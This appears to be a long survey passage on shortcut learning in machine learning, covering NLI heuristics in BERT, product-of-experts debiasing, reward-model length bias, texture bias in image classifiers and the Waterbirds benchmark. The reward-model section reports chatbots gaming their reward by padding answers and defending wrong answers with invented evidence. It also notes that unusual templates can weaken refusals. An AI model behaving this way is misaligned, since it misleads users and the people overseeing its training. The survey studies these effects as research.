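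BERT was right about half the time when the hypothesis repeated a clause that followed a word like "if" or "unless", but it was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The doctor saw the lawyer" became "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tasks, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to training data that doesn't show how that distinction matters to inference.

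People found HANS harder than MNLI but did not make the same mistakes as the models. Online workers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

The simplest remedy was to add training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. BERT could have learned the templates instead of a better rule, so the team also left some out of the training data. Without examples of entailed passive sentences, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because every passive premise in the added data was labeled "non-entailment". On another group's test of sentences comparing two things, its accuracy on non-entailments rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

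### Multiplying by a bias-only model

Someone who knows the cue but does not want to write thousands of examples can describe it with hand-engineered features. He, Zha and Wang (*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*) and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*) independently proposed this in 2019. The features go to a bias-only model that is present only during training, whereas in the earlier cases engineers gave such features to the model they wanted to use.

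Clark and colleagues wrote five features for word overlap:

- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether all its words appear in the premise
- the percentage of its words that do
- the average distance in meaning between the words of one sentence and their closest matches in the other
- the largest of those distances

They measured distance in meaning by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They trained a small linear classifier on the five features and then kept its weights fixed. He and colleagues used a richer set of features, including the shared and unshared words themselves, whether "not" or "n't" appeared, and the difference in length.

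Next, they trained the main model. For each training pair, let p(k) be the probability it gives to label k, and b(k) the probability from the bias-only model. The program multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̂(k) = p(k)·b(k) / Σⱼ p(j)·b(j)

This combination is called a *product of experts*. The loss is −ln p̂ for the correct label, and training changes only the main model. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use p alone.

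Suppose that all the words of a hypothesis appear in the premise, and that the bias-only model gives 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other labels. The main model has not learned anything yet, so it gives each label one third. The product is then 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Gradient descent raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p̂ and lowers its scores for the wrong labels in proportion to their p̂. In ordinary training, the same formulas apply with p in place of p̂. The push on the entailment score is therefore:

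| Correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | +0.67 | +0.10 |
| Neutral or contradiction | −0.33 | −0.90 |

The main model receives less than a sixth of the usual push when the cue gives the right answer, and nearly three times the usual push when the cue is wrong. If nine in ten such pairs are entailments, ordinary training moves the entailment score by an average of 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.57 per pair. With the product, the average is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, so training does not push the main model to connect overlap with entailment. The bias-only model already accounts for that connection. In the two-input model, counting the exceptions nine times as heavily had the same effect.

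If the bias-only model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, the main model trains as usual. If the bias-only model is always certain and always right, the main model gets no updates and learns nothing. The method therefore could not have fixed the COVID-19 detectors, because their training data contained no examples where the cue pointed to the wrong label.

He and colleagues tested the method by adding a word that named a label to the start of each hypothesis. They varied how often that label was correct in the training data, and chose the word at random in the test data. When the added label was correct in 90% of the training pairs, ordinary networks lost about 20% in accuracy, while those trained with the product lost at most about 5%. The bias-only model in this test received the whole hypothesis, so the researchers did not need to specify the exact cue.

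### Results on HANS and their cost

Clark and colleagues compared several ways of training BERT, averaging over eight runs. The table gives the averages over the three kinds of overlap:

| Training method | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments | HANS, all | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 26% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Product of experts | 65% | 71% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product with learned trust | 98% | 30% | 64.0% | 84.3% |
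| Learned trust with a penalty | 96% | 36% | 66.2% | 84.0% |
| Reweighting | 78% | 61% | 69.2% | 83.5% |

The product of experts raised BERT's overall score on HANS by only 5.5 points because two large changes partly offset each other. BERT rejected far more of the false entailments but also missed a third of the true ones. It no longer treated word overlap as proof of entailment, and seems instead to have given overlap too little weight.

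Reweighting, which trains the main model alone and gives less weight to pairs the bias-only model already predicts well, did slightly better overall. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, and suspect that the more complicated methods increased them. A single run is weak evidence on HANS, because scores can differ widely even with the same pretrained model and training data. Clark's ordinary BERT scored 49% on the non-entailments with lexical overlap, while McCoy's scored 16%.

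The two rows with learned trust address a flaw in the product. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Otherwise, the main model may learn to detect when the bias-only model is likely to be wrong and cancel out its prediction. The main model still makes this correction after training, when the bias-only model has been removed. Clark and colleagues produced this effect with a planted cue. Where the cue was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5%, instead of 33%, to the label the cue indicated.

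They therefore had the main model learn a number g for each input, which sets how much weight the bias-only model gets, and multiplied p(k) by b(k) raised to the power g. The main model could still learn the cue itself if it set g close to zero, so they added a penalty against this. On a test of questions about pictures, the version with the penalty raised accuracy from 39% to 52%. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, so these results are probably somewhat too high.

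He and colleagues report a better balance between entailments and non-entailments on HANS. They give F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct. Since half of HANS consists of entailments, one can calculate accuracies from these scores. BERT trained with their hand-engineered features recognised about 92% of the entailments and 45% of the non-entailments, compared with nearly 100% and 4% after ordinary training.

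Their method caused a larger loss of accuracy on ordinary data. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7% on MNLI and from 90.8% to 86.5% on SNLI. A simpler network that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI, presumably because it had little to use besides the words themselves. Some loss is expected on a test where the cue still works, but Clark and colleagues point out that the main model also learns less from everything else in the pairs that the cue solves, because those pairs hardly affect it.

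Deleting those pairs is much worse. Gururangan et al. had warned that removing contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, which creates a new cue. When He et al. tried deletion with their word-overlap features, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 51.7%. On HANS, it now labelled nearly every pair "not entailed" because it had learned to associate shared words with that label.

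### Rewriting pairs by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, changed the data without specifying any cue. They paid workers to edit one sentence in each of 2,500 SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct, changing no more than necessary. For a premise about a man with glasses, a worker changed "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which turned a contradiction into an entailment. Other workers checked the labels, and the team discarded about 9% of the data.

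Half of the new pairs keep the original hypothesis and change the premise. Each of these hypotheses appears once with every label, so its words and length cannot predict the answer, even if nobody has noticed the writers' habits. A network trained only on the original hypotheses had an accuracy of 69%. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on the original and revised hypotheses together, it did little better than guessing.

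After BERT was trained on only the original pairs, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on pairs with a rewritten premise. Training on both the original and revised pairs improved its accuracy considerably.

The workers took about four minutes per sentence, and the study, which also covered film reviews, cost $10,778. It produced 6,664 new training pairs for inference, about 1% of the size of SNLI. Writing five overlap features costs much less and lets researchers use every existing pair, but it only works against overlap. Rewriting works against any cue in the unchanged sentence, but it may not work against cues that depend on both sentences, because editing a premise also changes which words the two share.

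*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can guess labels from the hypotheses alone even when language models, rather than people, write them. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also worked better on another model's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some patterns.

Researchers still use the product of experts on SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the main cues for contradiction. Leaving out the product lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.2 points. This difference is weak evidence about shortcuts because SNLI's test pairs contain the same patterns as its training pairs.

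### Sentence templates in large language models

HANS tests classifiers trained on labelled pairs, but large language models receive their tasks as written instructions, so the form of the instruction can become a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, common sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If most questions with a certain template are about geography, a model may learn to give a geographical answer to any sentence with that template. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

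To test this under controlled conditions, they took facts from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, its own template. They then trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 of these sentences and tested it on variations. Some kept the template that belonged to the type of fact, and others borrowed one from an unrelated subject. These are the accuracies for the largest version, which has 13 billion weights:

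| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Using a borrowed template more than halved the accuracy, even when the wording came from the training data. With the usual template, replacing words with their antonyms made no difference, although it reversed the prompt's meaning. Smaller versions of the model behaved similarly. But nonsense sentences mostly failed, so the Paris answer in the opening example is more extreme than the typical result.

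This experiment shows that a large pretrained model can learn such a shortcut when each subject has only one template. Ordinary training data are less uniform, so Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by inserting data into fixed instructions. For one FlanV2 task, a version of SNLI with written explanations, they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. OLMo-2's accuracy was then 0.61 for instructions from the model's familiar set and 0.46 for others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.44 and 0.21, and for Llama-4-Maverick, 0.84 and 0.81.

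These figures are weaker evidence than the first experiment. The researchers could not see which instructions each model had trained on, so they counted an instruction as familiar if the model answered its original wording correctly. A model is more likely to answer correctly with synonyms if it did so with the original wording, so some gap between familiar and unfamiliar instructions would appear even without a shortcut. GPT-4o also did much better with antonyms or random words (0.89 for familiar instructions) than with synonyms, which is hard to explain by any simple rule.

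Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they cannot confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also report that an unfamiliar template can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. They did not test models that reason step by step before answering, and the makers of GPT-4o and Llama 4 have since released newer models, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to the leading models of 2026.

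### Reward models and long answers

Length, a minor cue in SNLI, has become a major one in chatbot training. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model* to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with high scores. People choose the longer answer more often, so the reward model can use length as a cue for quality.

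*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, favoured longer answers regardless of their content. A classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes on the examples it happens to meet, but training pushes a chatbot towards whatever raises its score. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard form of reinforcement learning doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). A version that rescaled the rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, an improvement that extra length cannot explain.

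Length is easy to correct for explicitly because it is easy to measure. *CoLD* (2025) lists several methods, the simplest of which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. If answer A has 200 tokens and a reward of 3.0, and answer B has 400 tokens and a reward of 3.4, a penalty of 0.003 per token gives A 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 and B 3.4 − 1.2 = 2.2, so A now ranks higher. This ranking is right if B's extra length is only repetition, but wrong if B contains a necessary step that A leaves out.

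The fixed penalty also assumes that every extra token raises the reward by the same amount. Another method subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length. If answers of about 200 tokens average 2.5 and those of about 400 average 3.2, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.2. A refinement estimates this average by fitting a line to the rewards of answers of nearby lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight. These corrections work like mean subtraction for microphones and have the same weakness. If longer answers really are better on average, the subtraction removes that difference too.

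Developers can also correct for length while they train the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the reward as the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + ρ·len(y)

Here x is the question, y the answer, r_q the quality, and ρ the reward per unit of length. The researchers include the length term in the training loss so that the model learns mainly quality, and they also balance the lengths in the training sample. Another method on *CoLD*'s list, a product of experts, combines one model of what people want with a second that specialises in length. The two ideas are closely related because adding scores before converting them to probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.

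Corrections for length bias do not always help. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes four reward models whose developers had already trained them to avoid this bias. Their rewards still rose with answer length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After a further correction, one correlation increased from 0.37 to 0.44, and the other three did not change significantly. These correlations do not prove that the reward models are biased, since good answers may tend to be longer. A tester could check for bias by padding an answer with repetition and seeing whether its reward rises.

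Replacing the reward model with a checklist may not remove the length cue either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the checklist points were for including something in the answer. Longer answers met more of these criteria but did no better on criteria about what to leave out.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can make a model rely more on another. This can happen when a reward model uses several correlated cues that each carry some information about quality. Similarly, a model could use wheezing in place of asthma after someone deleted the asthma column. A developer who penalises length would therefore also have to check whether the chatbot has begun to exploit another cue.

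Correcting a reward model for answer length cannot fix errors in the human choices it learns from. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study in which chatbots trained on human approval learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. People approved of their answers more often, although these were hardly more correct. A reward model that predicted those people's choices perfectly would still reward the invented evidence.

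## Texture and shape in image classifiers, before and after large-scale training

Researchers could test the word-overlap shortcut by writing sentences in which the shared words mislead. Texture is harder to separate from the object, because fur is part of a cat, unlike the grass around a cow. A network that recognised cats only by their fur would still fail on a line drawing or bronze statue of a cat. Until the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that image classifiers relied on shape instead, combining edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes.

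### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on convolutional networks (CNNs), using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, car and bottle. The texture for an animal was a close-up of its skin or fur, and the texture for a bottle was a picture filled with bottles. They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

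The researchers used only photographs and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly, so each network could recognise each cue on its own. Ten people saw each combined image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

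shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, gave the shape's category for 11.7% of the images and the texture's category for 48.4%. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among the answers that matched either shape or texture, so ResNet-50's was 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. The score ignores the other 39.9% of images, where the answer matched neither.

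In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, those people still gave many shape answers.

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet may rely on texture because it is enough to do well on that dataset. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline. Its top five predictions included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

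### Repainting the training pictures

The researchers built Stylized-ImageNet to make texture useless as a cue. They repainted every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The painting's brush strokes and colours replace textures such as fur or skin, while the outlines mostly remain.

The repainting program runs the photograph and the painting through a network and records how strongly each filter responds across each picture. For each filter, it takes the responses to the photograph, subtracts their average and divides by their spread, then multiplies by the painting's spread and adds the painting's average. Suppose a filter's responses have an average of 2 and a spread of 1 for the photograph, and an average of 10 and a spread of 4 for the painting. A response of 3 to the photograph then becomes (3 − 2)/1 × 4 + 10 = 14. A second network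 turns the adjusted responses back into a picture.

The network limited to 9-by-9 patches scored 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The repainting had therefore removed most of the useful local information. Training on the repainted pictures also raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflicting images from 22% to 81%.

Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training ResNet-50. They measured each model's accuracy on the original ImageNet test, its error on images with 15 kinds of corruption (such as noise, blur and fog), and its average precision when used to locate objects in PASCAL VOC 2007.

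| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error (lower is better) | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7% |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0% |
| Both, then original again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1% |

The second row only weakly supports the researchers' view that the improvements came from the use of shape. Training on repainted pictures alone gave the network a strong shape bias, but the network was no better at detection and slightly worse on corrupted images overall. It handled noise better and changes in brightness much worse. The clear gains came from training on both original and repainted pictures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which repainting seemed to improve robustness independently of shape bias, and neither a shape bias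 nor a texture bias reliably predicted performance on new kinds of data.

The network in the last row also had much more training than the one in the first. It started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then made 45 passes through the combined collection and another 60 through the original pictures. Some of its 0.6-point gain in ImageNet accuracy may come from this extra training.

### Crops, blur and noise

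Hermann and colleagues asked whether the texture bias comes from the networks or from how people train them. They first used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many small S's. They trained some networks to name the large letter and others to name the small one. The networks trained on the large letter were at least as accurate as the others, which showed that convolutional networks can learn shape.

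Random cropping, a common form of data augmentation, strengthened the bias towards texture. During training, the network is usually shown a random crop of each picture, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A crop that small often contains fur but no complete outline. Using a fixed crop from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. As with Pomerleau's smeared road pictures, a change meant to help the network generalise had made another cue more useful.

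Hermann and colleagues added other alterations that weakened the texture cue, one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. They also tested the networks on human-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
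| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The first three changes produced most of the improvement on sketches and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. A higher shape bias is a poor goal in itself, because the remaining changes raised it from 36.1% to 62.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by another 4.8 points and improved results on sketches by less than a point.

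The training objective and the type of network mattered less. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0% when trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, and 40.4% after ordinary training with the same alterations. Replacing convolution with attention, in which the network learns how much each position should draw on others nearby, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

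Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks still contain information about shape. They trained simple classifiers on the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, these classifiers identified the shape with 66.2% accuracy and the texture with 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network's final layers therefore had access to information about shape, but it had little influence on the network's answers.

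### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the conflicting images. The "texture" in them also contains colours and local shapes, such as the outlines of small bottles. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so the images contain more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

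In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into nine pieces and shuffling them, and local shape by using 36 pieces instead. They removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale and reduced texture with a bilateral filter. This filter averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.

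Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. This time, people chose from an alphabetical list of names. The table gives the accuracy of people and of each network as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned by matching pictures from the internet with their captions.

| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
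|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when fine texture was removed from the pictures, but lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when they were cut into 36 pieces. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, large enough to show fur or skin, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost less accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

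The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network because the conflict test measures how it behaves when texture is misleading, and the removal test measures how it behaves when texture is missing. Suppose a network calculates its score for "cat" by adding +1 or −1 for shape and +1.5 or −1.5 for texture. When shape and texture disagree, the sign of the score always matches the texture, so the shape bias is 0%. When a filter removes the texture completely, shape alone still gives the score the correct sign, so the network loses no accuracy.

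The removal test does not weaken the cues equally, so its results cannot show which cue matters more. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, and these may themselves cause errors.

The two groups also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a texture, but Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. "Biased towards texture" is therefore too simple a description of these networks. Still, both groups' results indicate that the networks relied far more on small patterns than on the shape of the whole object. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy after shuffling nine large pieces of each image had destroyed the object's overall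 outline.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial photographs, where it depended much more on texture than it did on everyday photographs. Classes such as fields and residential areas largely consist of repeated patterns, so texture is part of the core feature. Medical classifiers tended to depend on colour, which doctors also use to make diagnoses from skin and tissue samples. In both cases, training on repainted pictures would remove useful information.

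### Larger models and more pictures

Gwern Branwen predicted that general features would overwhelm shortcuts as training data grew. For texture, the strongest evidence for this comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. The paper's largest model had about 860 times as many weights as ResNet-50, and its training data included 4 billion images. After further training on ImageNet, one version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a machine-learning model at the time. Most earlier models had a shape bias of 20–30%, and people have one of 96%.

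This result does not show how much of the increase came from size, because the newer networks also differed from earlier ones in data, architecture and training method. In Burgert and colleagues' test, modern training alone more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. For models that combine an image network with a language model, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports no apparent correlation between the language model's size and shape bias. OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) had one of the lowest shape biases in that study.

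The paper on the 22-billion-weight model also reports tests on face photographs in which labels such as "smiling" were more common for one gender than the other. Larger models were more accurate and had smaller accuracy gaps between men and women. But the difference in how often they gave each gender a label did not shrink with size, because an accurate model reproduces the difference in its data.

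### Logos and people in pretrained models

CLIP came closest to people in the removal test, but it can still rely on a logo. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in models that learn without class labels. Developers train many smaller classifiers on the output of these models, a list of numbers for each picture, so a fault in the pretrained model can affect all of them.

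To find out why a model treats two pictures as similar, the researchers extended layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that had exposed the horse tag, to pairs of pictures. The usual measure of similarity takes the model's list of numbers for each picture, multiplies the two lists item by item, and adds the products. Suppose a logo contributes 4 to one item in the first picture's list and a truck contributes 1, for a total of 5. In the second picture's list, the logo contributes 2 to the same item and the truck 1, for a total of 3. The product is 15, of which 4 × 2 = 8 comes from the two logos, 1 × 1 = 1 from the two trucks, and the other 6 from the mixed pairs. The logos therefore account for most of this item's contribution to the similarity.

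For CLIP, this method highlighted a logo in the lower left corner of garbage truck pictures. For fish pictures, all the models trained without labels responded to the people holding the fish rather than to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested simple classifiers built on each model. In one test, they added the logo to every truck picture. In another, they selected fish pictures that included people and balanced the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the kind of fish.

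| Pretrained model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo affected only CLIP noticeably, presumably because text in a picture often helps to match it with its caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same picture. A person in the centre appears in most crops, so people are a convenient cue. The drops on fish are harder to interpret, because pictures with people may be more difficult to classify, and even the model trained with labels lost 2 points on them.

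PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, had a similar fault. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to build a COVID-19 classifier, again taking most of the negative X-rays from the NIH and all the positive ones from a collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6% with both classes weighted equally. It rejected all 45 negative NIH X-rays in the test but flagged 10 of the 25 negative ones from GitHub (40%) as positive. The similarity analysis showed that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-19 X-rays by the text printed on them. The sample is small, but DeGrave and colleagues found the same kind of error in detectors trained directly on X-rays.

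To fix the truck classifier, the researchers removed the units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. The edit did not reduce accuracy, which was then 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with the logo. The same edit would presumably harm a classifier that has to read street signs.

### A factory detector and a better resizing program

Kauffmann and colleagues found another unintended cue in detectors of manufacturing faults, which learn only from pictures of faultless products. One simple version compares a new picture pixel by pixel with the training pictures and reports a fault if even the closest ones differ too much from it.

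The detector did well on five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, with an average F1 score of 0.92. But part of each difference came from fine background noise that a crude resizing program had left in the pictures. When the researchers improved the pictures by using a resizing program that smooths such noise, all the differences became smaller and more of the faulty products fell below the threshold. The detector then missed 26% of faults, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

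The remedy was a handwritten filter that blurred every picture before the comparison. It raised the score to 0.94 with the old resizing program and 0.93 with the new one. The blur also helped PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares the output of a pretrained network instead of pixels. PatchCore's score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the resizing program changed, but with the blur it was 0.97 before the change and 0.96 after it. The misleading cue here was in the fine detail, which blurring removes, so this filter does the opposite of the Philco engineers' edge filter.

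*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it examined relied on unintended cues. The detectors relied on different cues, so combining several of them reduced the problem.

### Traces of the camera and the file format

Cameras and image processing leave traces in photographs that are invisible to people but can predict a picture's content. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts*, including those left by JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. In LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the internet, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because the photographers stand further away.

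To test whether such correlations cause networks to learn the traces, the researchers recompressed ImageNet. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of the 1,000 classes, so knowing a picture's setting would narrow its class to about 45 possibilities. They varied the share of pictures that received their class's setting and gave the rest a random one. As the share rose, ResNet-50's accuracy improved on test pictures compressed under the same scheme and eventually fell on the original test pictures. The network also revealed more about a picture's resizing and the make of its camera, although the researchers had manipulated only compression.

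A second test measured whether these traces interfere with recognition. A simple classifier labeled each test picture according to the pictures for which the pretrained model gave the most similar output. In one version, pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's compression and all others did not. In the other version, the wrong classes shared it. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions would show that compression affects which pictures the model treats as similar. This difference also grew with the correlation in the training data.

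The natural correlations are much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression traces, so a larger dataset did not remove this cue, though the two versions also differ in other ways. A more controlled comparison used three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, in which the association between camera settings and topic was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily misled by camera settings and the worst at recognising content.

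Training with familiar augmentations (colour distortion, blur and converting some pictures to greyscale) made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to both cameras and processing. Its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted images. Colour distortion and blur had also reduced texture bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because texture and the traces left by cameras and processing both depend on fine detail.

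Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to already trained models to transform their output. They alternated between training a classifier to identify the compression setting from the new output and training the layer to make that classifier as uncertain as possible while keeping the new output close to the original. This also reduced sensitivity to camera traces, without lowering accuracy on ImageNet. It often helped on sketches and corrupted images, especially for models like CLIP that were initially very sensitive, but it sometimes made less sensitive models worse.

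Suppressing one of these traces therefore weakened the others, perhaps because a network detects them all from similar fine patterns. Stojnić and colleagues note that an earlier study found the opposite for visible cues such as watermarks, where removing one strengthened others.

Removing the traces is not always desirable. Networks trained with strong correlations between compression and class were better at telling computer-generated pictures from real photographs, a task for which fine traces are part of the core feature. For ordinary recognition, Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much the traces affect the many systems built on pretrained models. Kauffmann and colleagues' truck and fish tests used only models based on ResNet-50. The results show that pretrained models can still need handmade protection, but not whether a much larger model would need less.

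## Birds on land and water backgrounds: a shortcut built to be measured

Texture and compression traces run through a whole photograph, so they are hard to remove without changing the object too. A background is easier to replace. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so they could choose how often the background matched the bird. Researchers now use the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, as a standard test of methods that make networks rely less on a cue.

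### Four groups of pictures

The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs that includes the exact outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. For backgrounds, they used photographs of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which produced four groups of very different sizes:

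| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would be right for 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95%. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst, would be 0%.

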